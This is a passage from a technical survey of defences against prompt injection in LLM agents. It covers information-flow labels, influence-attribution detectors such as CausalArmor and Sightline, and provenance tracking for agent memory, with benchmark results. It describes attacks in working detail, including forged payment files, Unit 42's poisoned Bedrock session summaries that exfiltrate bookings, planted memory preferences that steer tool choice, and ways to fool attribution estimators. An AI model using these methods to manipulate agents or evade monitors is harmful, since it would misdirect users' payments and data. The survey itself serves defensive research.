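Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori. Its privileged model writes a plan and tests it on mock data, where any error messages are harmless. It then writes a final plan, which runs on the real data without retries. The plan may contain endorsements, but the model has to choose them before it reads anything untrusted.

They tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing 16 user tasks with nine injections each and running every pair three times on each of three models. Two of the 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. They also ran CaMeL on two of the models, with its policy checks on and off:

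| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
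| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL has fewer attacked runs because some did not complete. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error for results without attacks are about 19 to 27 percentage points, so Randori could be noticeably better or worse than CaMeL with its checks off.

Randori completed far more tasks than CaMeL with its checks on, but the two systems enforced different rules. Randori can endorse data, and its tool policies are looser. For example, it requires a trusted recipient for immediate payments but only a trusted amount for scheduled ones. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate on MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%, still above CaMeL's 37.5%, so endorsement seems to explain only part of the difference.

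The benchmark was also a weak test of the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the injection needed a tool call or file read that the plan would never contain, so a fixed plan was usually enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs account for 423 of Randori's attacked runs and both of the successful attacks. But even with CaMeL's checks off, attacks succeeded in only three of 282 runs on those pairs.

A fixed plan can fail to protect an agent if it lets untrusted text choose which tools to run, as happened in CaMeL's other two failures. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with an option for every tool, so the contents of the file could select any of them.

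### How the two attacks succeeded

Both successful attacks on Randori paired the same user task with the same attack. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's plan endorsed the details in the file, so the payment passed the checks.

The attack does not contradict the theorems, because secrets were still protected and the integrity guarantee applies only to plans without endorsement. Removing endorsement blocks the attack but also blocks the legitimate task, because the labels are the same whether the file contains a real bill or a forged one. The CaMeL paper treats the same case as outside its threat model. The invoice system would have this weakness if the clerk asked it to pay whatever was due and its plan endorsed `bank_account` on that basis.

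The theorems also depend on developers labelling sources correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool.

### Leaks that an injection adds

Noninterference also rules out agents that disclose information on purpose. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. Anyone who sends a request learns about the calendar, as the user wanted, but the reply violates noninterference. The paper proposes instead that an injection counts as a leak only if it reveals something the agent would never have revealed in normal operation.

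Its definition compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both have the same plan and the same monitor, which is software that allows or refuses each tool call, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs, $r_1$ and $r_2$, with secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, such that

$$\mathrm{Act}(r_1) = \mathrm{Act}(r_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Obs}(r_1) \neq \mathrm{Obs}(r_2).$$

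The attacker does the same thing in both runs but sees different results, so it can tell the secrets apart. The real agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two secrets, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs.

The attacker can send the reference agent different messages from those it sends the assistant. The assistant therefore passes if an injection makes it send the calendar, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent reveal the same information. It fails if the injection also makes it send a password reset code, because no email could make the reference agent reveal that code.

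The earlier example in which a quarantined model quotes private notes in an email reply also fails. In a second version, the software tags the reply as private because the model computed it from the notes, and the monitor refuses to send it. That agent is relatively secure whatever the quarantined model does, but it can't send an honest reply. It also becomes insecure if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, for example in an error message, though seeing only which tool the monitor refused is harmless.

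In a third version, the tags follow data but not control flow. The plan asks the quarantined model a question, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes the tag check. An injection can make the model answer 1 only when the notes have a certain value, so the attacker learns from the number whether they do.

These tags work like those in CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode, which the formal model doesn't include, is designed to close this gap by tagging values with the conditions that control them. Garby and colleagues' balance program shows that such tracking must also account for assignments that the program skips.

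The three properties give different results for these agents:

| Agent under attack | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the calendar, as it would for a genuine request | fails | fails | passes |
| Also sends the reset code | fails | fails | fails |
| Sends 1 or 0 depending on private notes | fails | passes | fails |

Relative security can be too lenient. Suppose an agent normally tells the attacker whether a guess at a PIN is correct, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. The attacker could distinguish any two PINs in the reference agent by guessing one of them, so the agent passes even though a single guess normally reveals only one bit. A stricter definition rules out this case by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen independently of the secret.

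The researchers used the proof checker Isabelle to verify results for 25 small example agents, along with some general theorems. One theorem covers a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text and never restores them. It assumes that each injection adds a single call and that the attacker sees only the contents and order of outgoing messages. Under these assumptions, any plan is relatively secure against the injections if the monitor withdraws every tool they could call. The invoice system can't withdraw its payment tool this way, because it has to read the email before paying.

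The definition covers only information leaks, and only in agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted text. It does not cover an injection that sends money to the attacker without revealing a secret, so an invoice agent could be relatively secure under the definition and still pay the wrong account.

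## Estimating which source influenced a model's output

Under the taint-tracking rule, a reply gets the labels of everything the model read. This is sound but possibly too conservative, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. They designed FIDES so that it could use a more permissive estimate, but they did not test one.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the rule adds an unnecessary label, using language model calls in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request. The rule is therefore right about most inputs, but a single unused email is enough for it to label the whole reply untrusted.

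Searching the output for copied words is an alternative that takes little compute. It would find an account number that the model copied exactly, but it would miss a translated sentence or an email whose only effect was to make the agent choose a different tool.

### Removing one source at a time

Leave-one-out attribution estimates a source's influence by removing it and measuring how much less likely the same output becomes. If $C$ is everything the model read, $Y$ is its output and $X$ is one source, the influence of $X$ is

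$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X).$$

The model processes the shortened text followed by the original output, and software records the probability the model assigns to that output. The model doesn't have to generate any new text.

Suppose an agent has read the clerk's request, an emailed invoice and a reminder from the same stranger, and now proposes a payment to the stranger's account. The probabilities in this table are invented. In the first case only the invoice contains the account number, and in the second the reminder repeats it:

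| Text removed | Probability of the payment, number in invoice only | Influence | Probability of the payment, number in both emails | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | | 0.80 | |
| Clerk's request | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Invoice | 0.01 | 4.38 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Reminder | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Both emails | 0.01 | 4.38 | 0.01 | 4.38 |

In the first case, the invoice has by far the most influence. In the second, removing either email changes almost nothing because the other still supplies the number. The clerk's request then gets the highest score of any single source, although the account number came entirely from the stranger. Removing both emails reveals their influence, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra source.

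Xu and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a text contains interchangeable copies of the same content. They also tested leave-one-out attribution on duplicated content, where its AUROC was between 54.0 and 68.8. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a method ranks an input that affected the output above one that did not, so guessing scores 50.

### Writing the answer again without the untrusted text

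*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses removal to find a less restrictive label for an answer. The method takes a prompt $x$, a set of labelled documents $C$ and the model's first answer $y$, then removes documents by label instead of one by one. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, it removes all the untrusted documents together, so two hostile emails can't mask each other's influence.

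The method scores the original answer with each set of documents by its negative perplexity:

$$U(C) = -\left(\prod_{i=1}^{|y|} P(y_i \mid x, C, y_{<i})\right)^{-1/|y|}.$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives each token of the answer. If $C'$ is the set of trusted documents, the answer may have a trusted label when

$$U(C) - U(C') \leq \lambda,$$

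where $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. For example, if the average probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 without the untrusted documents, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 2, and the developer would have to tolerate a difference of 0.75.

If the answer passes, the system discards it, runs the model again on the trusted documents alone, and returns the new answer with a trusted label. The label is reliable even if an injection manipulates the comparison, because the model never reads the injection while writing the new answer. A wrong estimate can make that answer worse, but the label will still be correct.

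Untrusted text can still affect whether the system returns the old answer or the new one, which is the kind of implicit flow that Garby and colleagues studied. If the labels protect secrets, someone who sees that an answer is labeled public could infer that the secret documents made little difference to it.

With two labels, the method needs one extra scoring pass and, if the answer passes, one more run to write the new answer. More labels can require much more computation. In one test, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, which gave about 16,000 possible combinations.

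Siddiqui and colleagues ran that test on 64 questions about invented personal records, using two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. With both, the method found exactly the right set of labels for 85.9% of the questions. Asking the model which documents had influenced its answer worked for only 1.6% with the smaller model and 12.7% with the larger.

News articles were harder. Of 3,465 questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted articles, 647 allowed a less restrictive label. The smaller model found that label for 56.7% of the 647, but 22.7% of the labels it relaxed were for answers that needed the untrusted article. When a search tool had to find the articles first, these figures were 49.8% and 30.3%. These errors would have led to poor answers because the model would have had to write them without an article it needed.

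A smaller test used 40 agent conversations, and a better label was possible in 20 of them. The researchers report an improvement in more than 85% of cases, presumably counting only those 20.

The method could help with an invoice whose account number appears in both the email and the supplier register, because the agent could then take the number from the register without reading the email. It would not help if the number appears only in the email, because the payment would become very unlikely without the email.

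### CausalArmor's comparison with the user's request

In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) use leave-one-out attribution to detect injections. Their software runs only when an agent that has read untrusted text proposes a consequential action, such as sending a message or running code. It compares the influence of each untrusted tool result with that of the user's request.

A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates the probabilities, because commercial models often don't reveal theirs. For $n$ tool results, it scores $n+2$ versions of the conversation in one batch: the full version, one without the user's request, and one without each result. The software divides each influence by the number of tokens in the proposed action to get $\bar{\Delta}$, and flags a result $S$ if

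$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau,$$

where $U$ is the user's request. At the default setting, $\tau = 0$, a result has to have more influence than the request. In the invented example, this would flag the invoice in the first case and neither email in the second.

A language model then rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions, and the software deletes any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the original. The agent chooses its action again, and the new action runs without another check.

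Kim, Parmar and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that an attack succeeds within $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{success}) \leq T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of harmful actions available. The margin $\beta$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct action when the flagged text is absent, and $\gamma$ is the additional advantage the rewritten text gives that action. With 10 steps and 5 harmful actions, a combined margin of 8 gives a bound of 1.7%. A combined margin of 3 gives a bound above 100%, which provides no guarantee. The proof assumes that the rewriting works well enough to make $\gamma$ positive.

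They tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three styles of injection:

| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CausalArmor | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, CausalArmor | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1% to 32.5% | 0.4% to 0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% to 19.0% | 0.0% to 0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
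| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% to 8.9% | 0.0% to 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

The CausalArmor paper doesn't report how often the defence flagged harmless text. The loss of 6 to 7 percentage points on the two stronger models suggests that false alarms reduced performance somewhat. A defence that checked all tool output was about as secure on those models, but it completed only 74.2% and 77.3% of the tasks and took longer.

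In a harder test, an attacker model read the agent's conversation with a customer and rewrote a shop's product catalogue, tailoring it to that conversation. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

CausalArmor would give little protection against a false account number. It instructs its rewriting model to remove commands and keep facts relevant to the user's request. An account number on an invoice is such a fact, so the software could correctly flag the invoice, rewrite it and still let the agent pay the attacker.

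### Measuring attention

Xu and colleagues measure attention instead of removing text. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text as it predicts the next token. Their tool, Sightline, runs an open model once over a recorded prompt and output. For each of the model's attention heads (often more than a thousand), it records how much attention went to each input. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples uses these measurements to score whether the output used the input.

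They set the threshold so that the tool misses at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of the inputs that mattered. They take one such input from each of $n$ families of repositories, sort the scores, and use the $k$-th lowest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

With 999 families and $\alpha = 1\%$, $k$ is 10. Inputs that score below the threshold lose their labels.

At this setting, Sightline missed about 1% of the inputs that mattered and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. It took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It scored 99.0 to 100.0 on duplicated content, where leave-one-out attribution had done little better than guessing.

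Another approach measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input. *GIF* (2026) makes these changes to the model's internal representation of the input and defines influence as the mutual information between the changes and the output. Xu and colleagues proved that this kind of signal fades as the model becomes more confident. If the model gives its output a probability of $p$, the upper bound on the signal contains a factor of $1-p$, which is only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. An email that completely determines a yes-or-no answer could therefore appear to have almost no influence.

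Sightline's 1% is an average that holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can look for unusual cases. Xu and colleagues proved that an input can determine the output while receiving almost no attention, although they found no example among 11,746 inputs that mattered to one of their models. In a test on an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the policy.

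### NeuroTaint's reconstruction from the log

Investigators sometimes have only a log of what an agent did. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which analyses such logs to find links between untrusted sources and consequential actions. A developer lists which tools count as sources and which as actions. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the run and stores source labels with anything the agent saves to memory, so it can connect an action to a document from an earlier session.

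For each action, NeuroTaint first searches for content from the source. It looks for a unique marker that it had added to the source text, then for a shared sequence of characters. If $s$ is the source and $a$ is the text of the action, the second check requires

$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(s,a)|}{\min(|s|,|a|)} \geq 0.15,$$

where LCS is their longest common subsequence. It then compares the meanings of the two texts using embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. It does this for the whole source and also for short pieces of it, since a long page can bury one hostile paragraph.

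If NeuroTaint finds no match, it uses a language model to compare the log with a version where a neutral placeholder replaces the source, and to judge whether the agent would still have acted. The model also outputs a confidence score, but nobody has calibrated it. NeuroTaint replaces only one source at a time, so two emails with the same account number could mask each other's influence here too.

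Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, and in half of them a source influenced an action. It found 187 of the 200 real links, including 37 of the 40 where the source changed the agent's decision without leaving any words in the action. It also raised 16 false alarms, including one in each of the 14 scenarios where the action merely covered the same topic as the source. Supplier emails and payment records often cover the same topics, so an auditor could expect many false links between them.

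The low false alarm rate elsewhere may also be optimistic. The researchers usually required a similarity of 0.60 between meanings, but raised this to 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those are the scenarios without a real link, the researchers set the threshold using information that an auditor would not have.

The version of FIDES compared with NeuroTaint found 108 of the 200 links and raised 106 false alarms. It reported nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks. A tracker that joined every label would have flagged actions in those four, so the comparison is a poor guide to how conservative labels perform.

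The analysis ran after the agent had finished and added an average of 0.25 seconds per execution. NeuroTaint needs one language model judgement for each source it tests, and each judgement used an average of 457 tokens.

### FlowSeal's second model

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) applies influence estimates to confidentiality. Its system, FlowSeal, is meant to stop an outsider from persuading an agent to reveal its user's secrets. It starts with a register of sensitive records, their owners and the people allowed to receive each record. Ordinary software intercepts every tool call and keeps a conservative list of the sensitive records the agent has read.

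The software allows the agent's messages to approved recipients and stops messages to recipients on a blocklist. For anyone else, a second model reads the listed records and the proposed message and replies only SAFE or BLOCKED. It doesn't read the agent's conversation, where the outsider may have presented the disclosure as routine work.

If $c$ is the message and $d$ is the destination, the software releases the message only if

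$$\ell(c) \sqsubseteq \ell(d) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{check}(c,d) = \text{SAFE}.$$

Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient through an intercepted call unless the second model makes a mistake.

They tested three ways of extracting secrets in 105 scenarios, running each scenario three times. The table gives the share of sensitive items leaked by an agent whose prompt required identity and consent checks, and by one with FlowSeal:

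| Outsider's method | Prompt with consent checks | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask it to delete the false entries from a list, which reveals the true ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Make the request by email and collect the answer on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal needs the second model to be useful. With it, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced every answer from the second model with BLOCKED, the agent completed none. When they replaced every answer with SAFE, the agent completed 79.4%, but leakage from the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%.

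The researchers don't give a separate false alarm rate for the second model. They report that it sometimes misses paraphrased secrets and blocks harmless messages that mention a record by name. In scenarios where the owner would consent if asked, the agent with FlowSeal shared the information 32.7% of the time, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

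FlowSeal increased the average number of model calls per run from 46.7 to 57.1, partly because the agent rewrote blocked messages and tried again.

### Why influence is not authority

A source can have a large influence for a good reason. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks a banking agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase. The user doesn't state the new amount, so the agent has to get it from the notice. In the version that Kim, Parmar and colleagues describe, the notice also contains an injected instruction to send money to a stranger. A high influence score for the whole notice doesn't show whether the agent is adjusting the rent payment, as the user asked, or sending money to the stranger.

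Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish influence from support in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for recording what agents do. They point out that a false memory can cause an action without providing evidence for it. Authority requires more than evidence. An email from a genuine supplier may be good evidence that its bank details have changed, but the company may allow only its finance manager to change the register.

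A source can also have authority without any measurable influence. Suppose the company forbids payments above $5,000 and the agent proposes to pay $800. Removing the rule would probably not change the payment, so leave-one-out attribution would score the rule near zero, even though the payment is permitted only because it satisfies the rule.

Attackers can also manipulate the estimates, since they write some of the text that the estimators process. They can repeat an account number in several emails to defeat leave-one-out attribution. Kim, Parmar and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows which small model CausalArmor uses could test attacks on a copy, and they suggest keeping the model's identity secret or changing the model regularly. NeuroTaint's judge reads a log that may contain other hostile text even after the software removes the source under test. FlowSeal's second model is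 better isolated, but an outsider may have dictated part of the message it checks. Shim and colleagues also excluded prompt injection from their threat model.

### When an estimate can change a label

The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on how the system uses it. If the estimate only adds warnings to a system that already enforces conservative labels, an attacker who fools it gains nothing, because the labels still apply. If the system uses the estimate to remove labels, the same attacker gets untrusted text treated as trusted.

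A system can safely relax a label if it also replaces the output with one generated only from permitted sources, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. The new label is then correct even if the estimate of influence was poor. In the invoice system, this could produce a trusted account number from the supplier register, but the amount would still be untrusted if it appeared only in the email.

If the system keeps the original output, the label is only as reliable as the estimate. A company might accept a 1% miss rate when choosing which internal drafts an employee should review first. It should not accept that rate when authorising payments, because an attacker can send many invoices and needs only one to succeed.

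For payments, the company can keep the conservative label and use the estimate for auditing. Before a payment, the estimate could show the clerk which email probably supplied the account number. After a fraud, it could help investigators find other payments that may have depended on the same email. They would have to confirm that dependence from the original records.

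## Keeping trust levels attached to stored memories

Many agents save notes for later sessions, so an email that an agent reads in one session can influence a payment made long afterward. A memory writer, usually a language model, condenses a session into short notes. When the user makes a new request, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the privileged model's input.

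Suppose that in March the invoice agent reads a stranger's email that gives a new account number for Norwood Paper, a real supplier. The memory writer saves a note that payments to Norwood go to that account. In April the clerk asks the agent to pay Norwood, and the software retrieves the note. The email is no longer in the conversation, so a taint tracker that labels only the current conversation finds nothing untrusted. Compaction can lose a source in the same way, but a stored note can also affect later, unrelated tasks.

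### A poisoned session summary on Amazon Bedrock

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated such an attack in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The group built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for building agents, and turned on the memory feature. At the end of each session, a language model summarises the user's goals and the agent's actions. Bedrock can keep these summaries for up to 365 days, and it inserts them into the system instructions of later sessions.

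The victim gave the assistant a link to the attacker's web page. Hidden text on the page imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the summariser's instructions, much like the forged labels in Dabirsiaghi's tests. The assistant's reply looked normal because the injection targeted only the summariser. Days later, the victim booked a trip in a new session. The assistant made the booking and sent the details to the attacker's server without telling the victim.

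Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts but left its injection filter, Bedrock Guardrails, turned off. Amazon replied that the filter protects effectively, and Unit 42 agreed that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack. Unit 42 gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work on an unfiltered agent but not how often it succeeds.

### Memory control-flow attacks

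*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a stored preference affects later tool calls. In a memory control-flow attack, a malicious memory changes which tools an agent calls, or their order, during a later harmless task. The researchers took 36 tools from each of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave the agent a safe and a risky version of each tool. They instructed the agent to prefer the safe version but allowed it to follow a user's strong long-term preference.

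The attacker asked the agent to store a preference for the risky tool. The researchers then started a new session without the old conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task. In one control condition the agent had no stored preference, and in another it had a preference for the safe tool. It never deviated in either. These are the ranges for malicious memories across both frameworks and three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash):

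| Effect of the malicious memory | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the risky tool | 97.2% to 100% |
| It skips or reorders safety steps | 52.8% to 69.4% |
| The preference carries over to other kinds of task | 97.2% to 100% |
| The preference lasts over a long series of tasks | 100% |
| The agent returns to the risky tool after a correction | 100% |

In one example, an agent with a stored preference for a "fast" workflow made a payment without first checking its risk or the user's identity.

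These rates are better evidence of how readily agents follow stored preferences than of how easily a stranger can plant one. The attacker's request was worded like a user's, and the agent had permission to follow such preferences. The benign memory asked for the tool the agent would have chosen anyway, so the experiment can't distinguish an attack from a real user who prefers the risky tool.

In a more realistic version, a summariser processed the request before the agent stored it. The summary kept the preference in only 61% to 64% of cases, but whenever it did, the agent followed the preference.

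As a defence, the researchers stored the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences. A stronger version also instructed the agent to give the rules priority. The table shows how often the agent still chose the risky tool:

| Framework | Memory design | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | One store | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| LangChain | Separate stores | 88.9% | 50.0% | 100% |
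| LangChain | Separate stores and priority instruction | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex | One store | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex | Separate stores | 94.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex | Separate stores and priority instruction | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

The defence is unreliable because the model still has to apply the priority rule itself, and it sometimes treated a strongly worded preference as if it were a rule.

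### The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, which Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) presented in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, leaves the decision to ordinary software. It stores each memory as a record with six parts:

$$m = (c, s, \tau, h, r, e).$$

| Part | Meaning | Value for the Norwood note |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | Content | Norwood's invoices go to account 4471 |
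| $s$ | Source | Incoming email |
| $\tau$ | Trust level | External |
| $h$ | Transformation history | Email, then summary |
| $r$ | Risk labels | Payment |
| $e$ | Whether it derives from outside content | Yes |

The language model writes only the content. The platform (the software around the model) fills in the other five parts from its own event log. An attacker can get the words "confirmed by the user" into the content, but the firewall doesn't use the content to decide what the memory can authorise.

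There are six trust levels, from lowest to highest:

$$\text{unknown} < \text{external} < \text{trusted tool} < \text{user history} < \text{user confirmed} < \text{system}.$$

A memory with no recorded source is labeled "unknown". The "trusted tool" level means only that the output came from that tool. If the tool read an outside web page, its output drops to "external".

Let $q$ be a claim in a memory $m$, such as an account number, and let $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ be the set of observations that support it. The central rule is

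$$\mathrm{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min\{\mathrm{auth}(o) : o \in \mathrm{supp}(q)\}.$$

A claim can have no more authority than its least trusted supporting source, no matter how a model rewrites it. The only exception is a recorded endorsement, which must specify the user, the target, the kind of action and the scope.

### Matching a tool call to its memories

When the agent proposes a tool call, the firewall finds the supporting memories without using a language model:

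1. If the call cites particular memories, the software uses those.
2. Otherwise, it converts each target, such as an account number or web address, to a standard form and looks for it in the memories' metadata. An exact match takes precedence over an alias.
3. If several memories match, it keeps them all and applies the lowest trust level among them.
4. If the match is partial, ambiguous or missing, it counts every retrieved memory as support.

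A confirmation counts only if it names the same target as the call. Without this condition, an agent could justify a payment to the attacker by citing an unrelated confirmation from the clerk.

The software then compares the resulting trust level with the minimum for that kind of action:

| Action | Minimum trust level |
|---|---|
| Search or read | External |
| Open a saved workflow or account page | User history |
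| Post, send an email or delete a file | User confirmed |
| Buy or pay | User confirmed |
| Change a password or other secret | User confirmed |

Suppose the Norwood note also includes a payment date that the clerk confirmed. The note now has two sources:

| Claim | Supporting sources | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Norwood on the fifth of each month | Clerk's confirmation | User confirmed |
| Norwood's account is 4471 | Stranger's email | External |
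| Pay account 4471 on the fifth | Both | External |

If the clerk asks when Norwood's next payment is due, the agent can use the note, because reading requires only external authority. If the agent tries to pay account 4471, the software refuses until the clerk confirms it, because the account number has too little authority. Each record has only one trust level, so the platform has to track the sources of the two claims separately. If the platform gave the whole note the level of its least trusted source, the payment date would become external too.

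Agreement between sources doesn't raise the authority of a claim. If the supplier register also listed account 4471, the claim would still be rated "external", the lower of "trusted tool" and "external". Even the register alone would not be enough, so the clerk has to confirm the account or include it in the request. *Trident*'s rule would interrupt the clerk less often because it permits capped payments to vendors on file.

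### How the firewall performed

Xu, Xiao and colleagues had several small language models write memories based on outside content and tested whether those memories led to unauthorised actions in a second task. They also included harmless tasks with high-risk actions that the user had confirmed. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of confirmed actions completed. In the first two columns, Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories:

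| Defence | Synthetic cases | Cases based on AgentDojo | Web server test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% / 100% | 49.0% / 4.2% | 100% / 100% |
| Content filter | 20.0% / 50.0% | 28.1% / 0% | 30.0% / 0% |
| Prompt injection filter | 93.3% / 100% | 49.0% / 4.2% | 100% / 100% |
| Gate without source records | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Full firewall | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

The injection filter made no difference because summarising had already removed the suspicious wording. In the web server test, an attack counted only if it changed something on the server, for example by deleting a file. With memories written by Llama3-8B, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded in every synthetic case.

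Memories can misstate their sources even when few attacks succeed. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories for the AgentDojo cases, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded, but 99.0% of the memories made outside content look like user history or another more authoritative source.

The researchers also tested parts of the firewall separately. Searching finished summaries for clues about their source did not reduce attacks, because the summaries no longer contained them. Asking the memory writer to mention sources in the text, without checking them before an action, left attack success at 96.7% with Qwen2.5-3B and 100% with Llama3-8B on the synthetic cases. The gate alone blocked every attack but also every confirmed action, since it had no record of the confirmations.

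A version that kept the source records but replaced the gate with a filter on the memories did as well as the full firewall in all four settings where it was tested. These results support keeping reliable records, but they don't show that the gate is better than the filter.

Using a language model to infer the source from the memory's text also failed. A strict version blocked every confirmed action, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks.

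The zero attack success rate follows largely from the test's design, because the researchers labelled the attacker's content as external and the policy forbids external content from authorising high-risk actions. Their tests of the matching step are more informative. These included aliases, partial matches and unrelated confirmed memories, among other difficulties, and the system blocked all 50 malicious cases and allowed all 50 confirmed actions. The sample is small, however, and the tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the matching rules.

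Poor retrieval can also block legitimate actions. The researchers added 20 irrelevant memories to 726 cases based on AgentDojo recordings. When the software retrieved only the ten most relevant memories, it often missed the user's confirmation, and the agent completed 79.4% of the confirmed actions. Retrieving 20 memories raised the completion rate to 99.0%.

### Missing and incorrect metadata

The firewall's guarantee assumes that the platform's records are intact, that each tool has the right risk label and that confirmations really come from the user. Xu, Xiao and colleagues changed the records to see what happens when these assumptions fail:

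| Fault in the records | Attack success | Confirmed actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of sources relabelled as user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered to "read" | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing data only makes the system more cautious, but false data lets attacks through nearly as often as the faults occur. Relabelling a source as user history did no harm because every high-risk action requires a confirmation. It could still let an attacker choose which saved workflow the agent opens, since that choice requires only user history.

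A genuine confirmation can still be mistaken. If an attacker phones the clerk and persuades them to confirm account 4471, the firewall will permit the payment. Xu, Xiao and colleagues excluded this kind of deception from their threat model. They also did not fully test chains of low-risk actions that are harmful in combination, or memories shared between agents.

### What signatures add

A digital signature can protect a stored record from later changes. The writer signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) compared signatures alone with a system that also records which earlier memories each new one came from. Signatures blocked entries that an outsider had written directly into memory, but not poisoned content that reached memory through the agent's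 normal process, including summaries of outside text, because the agent had signed those entries itself. Adding the ancestry records blocked all three kinds of attack.

Those results come from scripted tests without a language model. In a smaller test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the undefended agent made the attacker's tool call in 5 of 20 trials, and the agent with MemLineage never did.

MemLineage can treat every retrieved memory as a source of the new one, the cautious setting used in its main tests. It can instead estimate each source's influence and ignore sources below a threshold. If the estimated influence is 0.9 at the first rewriting step and falls by 30% at each further step, it is about 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label would disappear at that step. By default, MemLineage labels a memory as trusted if none of its sources exceeds the threshold, so an estimate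 that is too low can cause a stranger's claim to be labeled as trusted.

### Labels that pass between agents

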